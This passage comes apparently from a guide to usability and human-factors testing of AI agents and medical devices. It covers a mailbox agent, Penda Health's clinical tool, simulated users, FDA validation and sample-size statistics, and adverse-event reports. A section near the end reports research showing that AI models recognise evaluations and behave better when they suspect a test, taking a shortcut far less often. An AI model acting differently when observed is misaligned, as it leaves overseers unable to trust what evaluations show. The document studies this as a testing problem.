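The first and third rows are use errors, and the second is a close call. The stop message didn't take effect until the agent had finished its batch, so the customer's mail kept disappearing while three people thought they had solved the problem. The company had tested the button and it worked, but it was in the wrong room.

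The company adds a stop control to the phone. It disables the agent's account directly, without going through the chat, and then shows the last message the agent moved. The company also drops the "routine" label and turns off archiving by the page. The risk table gets one revised row and one new one:

| ID | User task | Possible use error | Hazardous situation | Potential harm | Severity | Critical task | Safeguard | How to test it |
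|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Stop the agent | Sends "stop" by chat and assumes that it worked | The agent keeps archiving mail that people need | The company loses a customer's order | 3 | **Yes** | A phone control that disables the account and confirms it | Staff stop the agent from another room |
| 5 | Clear the inbox at the end of the month | Archives a page of messages unread | A final demand sits unread in the archive | The supplier stops deliveries or sues | 3 | **Yes** | No "routine" label and no archiving by the page | A month-end mailbox and a ringing phone |

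The severity in row 2 was 4 when the agent's account could delete and send mail. It is now 3 because the new account can do neither.

The next round needs new participants because these five know about the final demand. A company with two receptionists will soon have tested both and may have to use staff from other departments, who will be less representative.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Developers can run a test with a copied mailbox without hurting anyone, but they eventually have to try a medical system with real patients, and they will still be discovering problems when they do.

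Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses a language model (GPT-4o in the version studied) to check a clinician's notes and point out possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool developed.

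In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback. They did so in only about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct and practical. Penda's own team audited 100 responses and rated none of them unsafe.

Some of the advice deserved to be ignored, however. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. At that rate, Penda's audit should have found about eight cases, but it found none. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, so the two sets of reviewers probably had different standards for what counts as harmful. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of the records.

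The second version, from January 2025, ran automatically in the background. Tests with clinicians led to several changes:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Advice arrived when the patient was leaving for the laboratory or pharmacy, after the clinician had explained the plan | The tool checks each section of the notes when the clinician moves on from it |
| Acknowledging one red alert triggered another check, and sometimes another alert, before the clinician had finished typing | Acknowledging an alert no longer triggers a check |
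| Red alerts appeared too often for missing details of the patient's history | Penda set a more lenient threshold, but kept red alerts for missing vital signs |
| Clinicians saw only red alerts, so they waited in case one was coming | A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks moderate ones that the clinician may choose to read |

The green tick is a good example of what a small test can find. When a screen shows no warning, the clinician can't tell whether the tool has found nothing or is still checking, but a designer might easily think the screen is clear enough.

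On 30 January 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. It ran silently for the other half, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that responses had become too slow to be useful because so many people were using the tool at once. Earlier tests had missed this problem. Engineers reduced the average wait to under three seconds.

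At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing the alerts had made little difference. In March Penda began coaching clinicians, appointed experienced colleagues to help them, and told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

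The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much less common errors were among clinicians who had it:

| Type of error | First month | From March |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests ordered | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

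The first-month figures for diagnosis and treatment are compatible with no effect. From March on, the tool prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits. Korom and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the coaching. That is plausible, but Penda had also made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the coaching.

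The doctors rated notes rather than watching consultations, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore be better record-keeping. Two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study and employs several of its authors. Visits took a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without.

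Testing in live care also exposes patients to unfixed problems. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red alerts were not reliably visible then, and Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician had seen them. A rehearsal with dozens of clinicians logged in at once might have found the slow responses, and perhaps the missing alerts, before clinicians used the tool with patients.

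DECIDE-AI, a guideline published in 2022 by an international group of experts, lists what researchers should report from early clinical studies of AI decision-support systems. It is meant for the stage between laboratory testing and a large trial. Its checklist has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should describe the users and their training, how the system fits into the work, any changes they made to it during the study, how often users followed its advice, and any errors and harm. They should also report on usability and on how users' performance changes with practice. The guideline doesn't set a minimum standard for a system's performance. Korom and colleagues followed a different guideline, for quality improvement studies, but their account of the slow responses and unhelpful alerts is the kind of detail that belongs in a DECIDE-AI report.

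### What a later trial found

Penda's patients did not clearly benefit in the first study. Among those who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. A later randomised trial in the same clinics used patients' health as its main measure, and Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

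The trial ran from April to July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,347 patients in the main analysis. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

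The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the control group. The interval is consistent with a useful benefit, no benefit or a slight harm. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was optimistic for a tool that gives advice.

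The notes improved, and reviewers were more likely to rate their diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness highly, with odds ratios of about 1.7. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) put this result in its headline, but the better decisions recorded in the notes haven't yet led to a measurable difference for patients.

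Clinicians still did not follow much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% completely and 57.3% in part, and the experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. One reason may be that the trial added no incentives to use the tool. Small tests can make an alert faster and easier to see, but a clinician who has read it may still disagree or be too busy to act.

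### Can a language model play the user?

Simulated users are attractive because they can run overnight and repeat the same task a thousand times. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) describes tools that generate many simulated users, have them click through a website and give the resulting data to a usability researcher. It reports that one such tool could detect improvements between two versions of an interface, but concludes that existing approaches are not based on data from a range of real people.

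In the British trial of medical chatbots, simulated patients did much better than real ones. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that direct comparisons of simulated and real users were still scarce, but two studies from 2026 provide clearer evidence. Both used τ-bench, which tests how an AI agent handles customer service requests, such as returning a purchase. A language model normally plays the customer.

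In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent look better than it did with people.

The simulated customers were too helpful and tended to give all the details at once, while a real customer might begin with a first name and a vague request. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's messages. People were more likely to complain when something went wrong. The simulators also rated the agent higher than people did on how human it seemed and on whether they would use it again.

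Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested an AI agent with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 shopping tasks. Simulation overestimated the agent's success on some tasks and underestimated it on others. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in three out of five simulated attempts, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had failed all five, it succeeded 30.8% of the time. Part of the second gap may come from selecting tasks by their simulated results, because a few successes were likely in further attempts even after five failures. Selection can't easily explain the first gap.

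The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). Testing with a single simulated "customer" would not reveal that difference, and simulation predicted the results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Seshadri and colleagues examined the causes of failure in 45 conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The user was the main cause in 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users, while the agent alone was responsible for 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. Simulated users are therefore better suited to finding the agent's mistakes than to finding use errors, which a formative evaluation most needs to find.

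Many of these simulators are now old models, and both studies used customer service tasks, so the exact figures may not apply to a current model playing a receptionist. But Zhou and colleagues found that, outside the GPT series, a model's general ability did not reliably predict how closely it resembled human users. When they told one simulator to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with instructions such as limiting politeness, which reduced the error for some groups.

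Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The mailbox company could have had a simulated receptionist send "stop" at 500 moments while a program counted how many messages the agent moved afterwards. Running this overnight would have exposed the delay in the chat before the company used five people's time. But it would not have shown that people might see the word "delivered" and go back to what they were doing, as three of the five did, because the program would have checked the mailbox to see whether the agent had stopped.

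## Judging the finished system before release

Once the maker stops changing the design, somebody has to decide whether to release it. The evidence comes from the last step of the IEC's process, the summative evaluation, which the FDA calls human factors validation testing. If this evaluation reveals a serious problem, the maker usually has to revise the design.

### Setting up the test

The FDA wants participants to represent the real users and perform every critical task. They have to use the final interface, including the labels and the manual, in conditions realistic enough for the results to apply to actual use.

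A maker's own employees know the product too well to take part in the test, except in rare cases where every user works for the maker, as with specialised repair staff. A test of a diabetes device should include people whose diabetes has damaged their eyesight or sense of touch. The test should also include rare tasks if an error in them could do serious harm. The maker has to define success for each task before the test begins.

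Participants should get about the same training as real users, which may be none. Because people forget what they learn, there should be a gap between the training and the test. Sometimes a lunch break is long enough, and sometimes the gap should be a day or more. The FDA does not accept a test as valid if the participants' training differed from what users will get.

The facilitator does not intervene during the session. Asking participants to think aloud is useful in a formative round but unacceptable here, because people don't normally work that way. The manual is available if users would have it in real life, but nobody tells participants to read it. If there is a telephone helpline, the person answering can't be in the room. Participants testing a defibrillator meant for the public get one attempt, because a bystander wouldn't get a second.

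Testers can't assess everything by watching people use a device. For example, a nurse may need to know never to use it in an oxygen-rich room, which is hard to stage. The FDA recommends testing this kind of knowledge with open, neutral questions.

### A cause for every error

The interview comes after the participant has finished all the scenarios. It can't replace observation, because people sometimes make several errors without noticing any of them and have no complaints. More often, according to the FDA, they make no errors on critical tasks but point out something confusing that could have caused one.

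In one of the FDA's invented examples, three participants start flushing an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. The observers can't tell why. In interviews, the three explain that the options on the screen confused them, and two participants who made no error mention the same problem. The manufacturer redesigns the screen, and nobody makes the error in the next test. Counting errors alone would have missed the other two participants' confusion.

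The maker has to look for the cause of every error and close call and decide whether a design change could prevent it. It can't promise the FDA more training or a clearer manual without testing whether these work, and it can't leave a fixable flaw for the next version.

Some errors remain anyway. In another example, several people don't disinfect a finger before pricking it to test their blood with a meter. They have read the warning and know about the risk of infection, but say "that's just not how I do it". The FDA would accept this risk because further changes to the interface probably wouldn't help and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk. But a maker could avoid more redesign by calling almost any persistent error a habit, so the FDA expects makers to demonstrate that reducing the risk further is impossible or impractical.

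The FDA doesn't set an acceptable error rate. It treats the test as mainly qualitative, a way to find out which part of the interface caused a problem and why. The test has too few participants to measure a low error rate, so the lack of a threshold is less lax than it may look to someone used to software benchmarks.

### When simulated use is not enough

Most summative evaluations simulate use of the device, but simulation isn't always possible. The FDA gives the example of a home dialysis machine, which people may use differently in a conference room than at home. The maker has to test such a machine in actual use, once a simulated test has shown that it is safe enough to try.

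A clinical trial can also serve as such a test, with some caution, because participants usually get different training and closer supervision than ordinary users. If they use the device at home, their own reports are not enough, because people leave things out and make mistakes.

An AI agent must be tested in actual use when the tester can't reproduce an important condition, such as a mailbox with years of history or the trust that staff build up over months. One cautious way to start is silent operation, in which the agent reads the real mail and records what it would have done while the staff sort everything by hand. Penda Health did something similar when it ran its tool silently for half of its clinicians.

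Silent operation tests only the agent, so the company would still need to test the agent and the staff together. In the British trial of medical chatbots, the models did far better alone than people did when using them.

### Why 15 participants

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Two groups are distinct if they perform different tasks or if their characteristics would probably affect how they use the device. A test of a device for both nurses and patients should therefore include at least 30 people.

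The number comes from a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people with varying computer experience used the same software. Faulkner took 100 samples of each size and checked how many of the known problems each sample had found:

| Users in the sample | Problems found by the worst sample | Problems found on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 86% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 15 | 90% | 97% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% |
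| 30 | 97% | 99% |

Testing 30 people instead of 15 raises the average share of problems found by only about two percentage points. The middle column gives a better reason not to test only five people, because a maker runs the test once and could get the sample that finds barely half of the problems.

These are percentages of known problems, so they exclude any problem that none of the 60 people encountered. If a problem affects one user in a hundred, the probability that all 60 avoid it is 0.99^60, or about 55%.

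According to the FDA, the published estimates behind such numbers depend on three assumptions, none of which reflects the real world: that each problem has a fixed and known probability of turning up, that every participant is equally likely to encounter it, and that encountering one problem doesn't affect the chance of encountering another.

Faulkner's figures show this too. Suppose every problem had the same probability p of affecting each user. Then n users would find a share of

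1 − (1 − p)^n

of the problems. Five users found 86% on average, which gives p ≈ 0.32. With that value, 15 users should have found 99.7%. They actually found 97%, so they missed about ten times as many problems as the formula predicts. The likely reason is that some problems affect nearly everybody and others hardly anybody. The first few participants find the common ones, and the rare ones are still there after 15.

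### What a test without errors can't rule out

The same formula gives the probability of seeing a particular problem at least once. If the problem affects 20% of users, the probability of seeing it in a test with 15 people is 1 − 0.8^15, or 96%. If it affects 1%, the probability is 1 − 0.99^15, or 14%.

Now suppose that all 15 people complete a task without error. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, set the probability of such a clean result to 5%:

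(1 − p)^15 = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 0.18. So even if none of the 15 people makes the error, nearly one user in five could still make it, at the usual 95% confidence level. For larger tests, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Error rate to rule out | Independent trials needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 14 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |

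No device maker will put 3,000 nurses through a simulation, so it makes sense to look for the causes of errors instead of their rates. A confusing screen is worth fixing whether it confuses 5% of users or 25%. But the maker can't find the cause of an error that nobody makes during the test, so for rare and serious errors it has to rely more on safeguards that work without anybody's attention.

In one of the FDA's sample analyses, a user connects fresh and used dialysis fluid to the wrong ports because the containers look alike and have identical connectors. If the maker responds with clearer labels, it has to test them with users. The analysis lists no such test for connectors that make the wrong connection impossible.

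### Repeated runs and varying output

Three thousand trials may be easier to run with an AI agent, which can run continuously, but the trials must be independent. Repeated trials with the same person don't meet that requirement.

Suppose one person in ten always misreads a certain label and everyone else always reads it correctly. If 15 people each try the task once, the probability that somebody misreads it is 1 − 0.9^15, or 79%. If three people each try it 100 times, the probability is only 1 − 0.9^3, or 27%. The 297 repeat trials don't raise it, because each person reads the label the same way every time.

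Real people are less consistent than that. Statisticians use a rough formula for the number of independent trials that repeated ones are worth:

effective trials = n · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the number of people, m is the number of trials per person, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. If 15 people each check 20 messages and ρ is 0.5, the 300 trials provide about as much information as 29 independent trials. People also learn during the test, so anyone who has just discovered one trap will look for the next.

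A model's runs can be correlated in the same way. Three thousand runs on one copy of a mailbox show how the agent handles that mailbox, but they are much weaker evidence of how it handles others. Using 300 different mailboxes ten times each would be better, and using 3,000 mailboxes once each would be better still.

The agent's varying output causes another problem. An infusion pump shows the same screen to everybody who presses the same buttons, but an agent may do something different in each session. Suppose it fails to mark a final demand as urgent once in 50 times, and the receptionist overlooks half of the unmarked demands. The company then loses

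0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01

or one demand in a hundred. In a test with 15 people and one demand each, the probability that the agent makes even one mistake is 1 − 0.98^15, or 26%. About three times out of four, no participant would have a mistake to catch. The company would see 15 clean sessions and might conclude that its staff are good at catching the agent's mistakes, when the test hadn't given them the chance.

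It is better to test the agent and its users separately. The company can run the agent alone on hundreds of mailboxes to measure how often it misses a demand. In the sessions with people, the company can script the agent's mistake so that every participant faces one. The scripted mistakes should copy real ones, and each session should include only one, since a person who keeps finding mislabelled mail will become unusually careful.

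### A test for the mailbox agent

After the changes in the last formative round, the agent marks urgent messages and archives only mail from listed senders. Staff can stop it from the desk or a phone, and only the office manager can add mail rules.

The receptionists have had a demonstration, the temps get a printed sheet, and the manager has different tasks, so they form three user groups. The FDA's minimum of 15 people per group would require 45 participants, but the company has only two receptionists and one manager.

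The minimum makes little sense for the permanent staff of a company this small, because testing both receptionists and the manager covers everybody who does those jobs. The test doesn't show how their successors would do, or how the current staff would do on another day, but testing 13 strangers wouldn't show the latter either. The agency could send anybody as a temp, so the company should test 15 temps who have never seen the agent. This reasoning about permanent staff doesn't apply to the developer, which sells the agent to many offices and should test 15 people from each group.

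Each temp gets the printed sheet in the morning and works under the same month-end conditions as in the formative round. This time the agent leaves one final demand unmarked and later starts archiving a customer's mail while the temp is in the stockroom. Each event happens only once, because anyone who has used the stop control already knows where it is. The receptionists know about the final demand from the formative round, so they get a different case, such as a notice that the office's insurance is about to lapse.

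The number of test runs needed for the agent alone depends on how many mistakes the company can tolerate. Suppose the company receives 24 final demands a year and could accept the agent overlooking one in a hundred. To support the claim that the agent meets this limit, the company needs to test it on about 300 different mailboxes, each with a different demand, without a miss. If the agent misses one, the company needs about 475 runs in total, with no further misses.

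If the agent passes and none of the 15 temps overlooks the unmarked demand, the upper limits are 1% for the agent and 18% for the temps. Multiplying them gives

0.01 × 0.18 = 0.0018

or at most one lost demand in about 550. That is roughly one every 23 years. (The confidence in the combined figure is at least 90% rather than 95%, because either limit could be wrong.) Showing the same thing by putting people and a live agent through whole sessions would take around 1,650 of them.

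The multiplication is valid only if the temps' result applies to the messages the agent overlooks. A final demand headed "Account update" looks harmless both to software and to a temp in a hurry, so the unmarked demand in the test should be one that the agent, or an earlier version of it, actually missed.

Now suppose one temp does leave the demand until the next day. The upper limit on the temps' failure rate rises from 18% to 28%, but the temp's explanation in the interview is more useful. The temp had read on the sheet that urgent messages have a red mark and assumed everything else could wait. The company could add a sentence to the sheet, but under the FDA's approach it would have to test the new sheet with new people. Showing unmarked mail from unknown senders at the top of the inbox would also need testing, but it would help people who don't read the sheet.

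### What makers have to send the FDA

Summative tests are expensive, and until this year makers often couldn't tell whether the FDA would want to see one. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), which the agency has applied since 1 August, contains a flowchart with four decision points:

| Decision point | Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|---|
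| A | Is this a change to a device that the FDA has already authorised? | Go to C | Go to B |
| B | Does the change affect the interface, users, uses, use environments, training or labelling? | Category 1 | Go to C |
| C | For a new device, are there critical tasks? For a changed one, are there new critical tasks, or effects on existing ones? | Category 2 | Go to D |
| D | Given the interface's history of use, its complexity and the existing safeguards, should the maker submit test data? | Category 2 | Category 3 |

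A maker can also answer yes at point A for a new device if its interface resembles that of one of the maker's marketed devices and the maker is reusing the human factors work from that device.

In category 1, the maker sends a conclusion and a short summary. In category 2, the maker also describes the users, environments, training, interface and known use problems, and explains why it is not sending test results. In category 3, the maker sends a full report, including the use-related risk analysis and the summative evaluation.

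The FDA's examples include an implanted infusion pump that gets a larger reservoir. This changes the label but no critical tasks, so the pump is in category 2. If the maker instead replaces the doctor's monochrome programming screen with a touchscreen and new icons, the pump is in category 3. A new single-use lancet has critical tasks but is in category 2 because it is simple and closely resembles lancets sold for years.

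The 2022 draft had no point D, and a yes at point C led straight to category 3. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, expects makers and the FDA to disagree about point D, for instance over whether a long record of safe use can outweigh a complex interface. FDA staff said in July that the weight of each consideration depends on the device. They also declined to define "complex interface", partly because artificial intelligence and adaptive algorithms keep changing what counts as complex.

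The categories determine only what a maker submits, and FDA staff confirmed that the same testing standard applies in all three. Lenz advises makers to be ready to share results they didn't have to submit, since reviewers may ask for them.

### A better lesion detector with the same screen

The FDA's example for category 1 is the lesion detector that gets a better algorithm but keeps the same interface. The answer is yes at point A and no at point B, so a short summary is enough. The FDA's sample summary is two paragraphs long.

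There is a good case for this rule. The doctor sees the same marks on the same screen and does the same things with them, so a new test with 15 doctors would mostly confirm what the old one found, while patients waited for software that finds more lesions. A usability test with 15 people would also be a poor way to find out whether the algorithm is better.

The weakness is that doctors adjust to what the software does. Let s be the share of lesions that the software marks and c the share of unmarked lesions that the doctor finds anyway. If the doctor never dismisses a correct mark, together they find

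s + (1 − s) · c

Suppose the old software marks 80% of lesions and the doctor, who knows that it misses some, finds 60% of the rest. Together they find 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 92%. The new software marks 90%. If the doctor still finds 60% of the rest, the total rises to 96%. But if the doctor comes to trust the software and finds only 20% of the rest, the total is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 92% again, and if the doctor finds less than 20%, patients are worse off than they were with the old software.

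These numbers are invented, and a fall from 60% to 20% would be large. Carelessness wouldn't have to cause all of it, though. The lesions that good software misses are probably also hard for people to see, so c could fall even if the doctor looked as carefully as before.

More false marks would cause the opposite problem. In one of the FDA's sample analyses, a user ignores a warning that a device is overheating because the device has given so many false alarms. An algorithm update could produce the same behaviour without any change to the interface.

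The FDA's older guidance covers changes in users' reliance on a device better than the lesion example does. When a maker modifies a device, its risk analysis should include every part of the users' interaction that the change affects, "either directly or indirectly". A change in reliance is a clear indirect effect. Since the user interface includes the device's logic, a maker could reasonably answer yes at point B when an algorithm starts marking different things. But the lesion example implies the answer is no, and most makers will presumably follow it.

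*FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions* (Henry and Forton, 2026) describes a separate FDA draft guidance from January 2025 that gives fairly extensive advice on human factors for AI-enabled devices. But a maker following the flowchart could still answer no at point B without asking about reliance.

Sending every algorithm update to category 3 wouldn't solve the problem either. Reliance builds up over weeks of use, so a test in which doctors use the new version for the first time would come out well only because they hadn't had time to become complacent.

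A more practical fix is to also ask at point B whether the change affects which mistakes the user has to catch or how often they occur. It usually will when the mailbox agent's developer installs a new model. The company could then rerun the 300 mailboxes overnight and, a month later, send itself a fake final demand that it knows the agent won't mark. If the demand sits unread for three days, the staff have probably stopped reading unmarked mail. Reports from the field can supplement these checks, but they come only after something has gone wrong.

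### When the model suspects a test

The agent is part of the equipment, but it also resembles a participant because it can notice the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models often recognise an evaluation, speculate about what it is testing and occasionally change their behaviour in response.

There is some evidence that models behave better when they suspect a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task designed to tempt them into taking a shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days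 and the comparison comes from a single, very obvious trap, so peralice calls the results tentative.

Hsu and Arnesen at OpenAI found a difference in the other direction. They studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was for.

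Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told. Saying only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference to the success rate. Naming the correct objective changed the rate substantially, and naming an incorrect one changed it substantially in the opposite direction. This may help explain the Fable result, since peralice's sentence named what the benchmark measured. A model that correctly identifies what the examiner is looking for can provide it, but it may do badly on a test it could have passed if it misidentifies the objective.

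People in device tests make the same kind of wrong guess. In another of the FDA's sample analyses, a participant doesn't check a component's expiry date because it didn't occur to them that a test might include expired parts. The FDA calls this a test artifact, an error caused by test conditions that differ from actual use, and the maker can set it aside. But if a maker has to dismiss many errors this way, the test was probably too artificial and may need repeating.

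Testers can't hide a test from human participants and can only make the work absorbing enough that they act more or less normally. With a model, testers can run the same task hundreds of times with and without a sentence about testing, and measure the difference. They can also look for guesses about the test in the model's written reasoning, which is a little like interviewing a participant after a session. A model's account may be incomplete, but so are people's, and the FDA notes that participants sometimes can't explain their errors. These checks may also get harder, since several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

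More runs don't help if the agent behaves differently because it has recognised the test. A developer who ran Fable 5.2 with the benchmark sentence 3,000 times would get a precise estimate that it takes the shortcut in about 7% of runs, even though it took the shortcut in 34% of runs without that sentence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

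For the mailbox company, this is another reason to run the agent silently on real mail. A made-up mailbox with 600 messages from invented suppliers may look like a test to a capable model, especially if one message is a final demand too perfect to be realistic. The company can compare how often the agent overlooks urgent messages in the made-up mailboxes and in the real one. If the rates differ by much, it should use the rate from the real mail and find out which features of the made-up mailboxes revealed the test.

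## Finding and classifying failures after release

Some failures appear only after release, because a test with 15 people will probably miss an error that one user in a hundred makes, and nobody can test a device with next year's phone software. Makers of medical devices sold in the United States have to report serious failures, and the reports are public, so anyone can see how much there is to learn from such records. For most AI agents, the nearest equivalent is a few public databases compiled largely from news reports.

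### Who has to report a device failure

Under federal rules, a manufacturer must report any death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days, or five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Importers, hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths and serious injuries. Patients and individual doctors can report voluntarily.

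*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists user error among the factors that can make an event reportable, so a manufacturer can't leave out an injury just because a nurse pressed the wrong button. But a hospital doesn't have to report a use error that hurt nobody. A tool so unhelpful that doctors ignore it has also failed, but usually nobody reports it.

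For decades these reports went into a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which is to replace seven databases and publish reports as they arrive. MAUDE was due to move into it in May. An industry guide from June, *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Chen, 2026), described the move as complete, but in July *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still described MAUDE as updated monthly, so it is unclear whether the old database has closed. The rules on what manufacturers must report have not changed, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026).

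Faster publication doesn't help if the reports are poor. The FDA used to let some device makers send quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports, but announced the end of that programme in 2019. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* which found that summary reporting had continued under exemptions the FDA never made public. In 38% of the summary reports, the maker chose "insufficient information" as the device problem. Another 11% wrongly listed a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 others.

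### 266 reports about machine-learning devices

The most detailed evidence on how AI devices fail in use comes from 266 reports that reached MAUDE between January 2015 and October 2021. Reviewers started from a list of 508 devices that earlier studies had called AI, searched for reports about them, and kept only the devices they could confirm used machine learning. That left 25. Two reviewers then read each report and sorted it by its main cause and by what happened to the patient:

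| Main cause | Reports | Reports of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A problem with the device | 248 | 33 (13%) |
| A problem with how somebody used it | 18 | 10 (56%) |

Use problems made up 7% of the reports but were 4.2 times as likely as other problems to involve harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). The reviewers also recorded where each problem arose between input and output. The problem was with the data entering the device in 218 reports (82%), while errors in the algorithm itself were the main cause in 25.

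These results seem to support the case for looking beyond the model, but they are weaker than they look.

In 203 of the 218 input problems, the device captured no data, usually because of a mechanical fault such as parts breaking or overheating, or scanner arms moving by themselves. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Excluding that model reduces input problems from 82% of the reports to about 41%. A scanner arm that hits a patient is a serious fault, but it would be the same fault in a scanner without machine learning.

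The mammography machine was involved in 26 of the 43 reports of harm, but the difference in harm remains when it is excluded. About half of the reported use problems still led to harm, compared with 11% or 12% of device problems (13% with the machine included).

The apparent link between use errors and harm might disappear after correcting for which events get reported. Manufacturers sent 241 of the 266 reports. They have to report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody was hurt, but they usually don't have to report a harmless use error with a working device. A radiographer who chooses the wrong setting, notices and repeats the scan has little reason to report it to the FDA.

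Suppose that use problems really lead to harm only 13% of the time, like device problems. Ten harmful cases would then imply about

10 / 0.133 = 75

use problems in all, of which 65 would be harmless. The reports include eight harmless ones. So if people reported only about one in eight of their harmless use errors, and all of the harmful ones, that would be enough to explain the whole difference. This seems quite possible. The figures are a good reason to investigate use errors, but they don't show that use errors are four times as dangerous as faults.

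### "The device functioned as designed"

The reports also depend on what manufacturers classify as use error. Five people used a home heart monitor while having heart attacks, and it showed a normal rhythm each time. The monitor could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, as its label explained. One of the five had a completely blocked artery and delayed going to hospital. The manufacturer attributed all five cases to use error.

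That may be correct by the FDA's definition, since the maker didn't expect people to use the monitor this way. But it is easy to foresee that someone with chest pain will take "normal" to mean their heart is fine. The maker could reasonably have tried a message on the result screen telling people with chest pain to call an ambulance.

In another case, someone planning a patient's radiotherapy from home during the pandemic, on a laptop with a small screen, accidentally clicked a function that moved the target area. The reviewers who approved the plan missed the change, and the first treatment went to the wrong place, though the report mentioned no harm to the patient. This is a clear use-environment mismatch. A warning that the target had moved might have prevented the error, but retraining the algorithm on more patients would not have.

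One maker of radiotherapy planning software responded well in two of its reports. The company wrote that the device had worked as designed, but said it would consider changes to prevent similar use errors.

### Later reviews

More recent counts cover more devices but are not much more informative. One count found 489 reported events among 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. All of them involved just 36 devices. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports for a similar set of 823 devices. The near doubling shows how much a count depends on the method for matching reports to devices.

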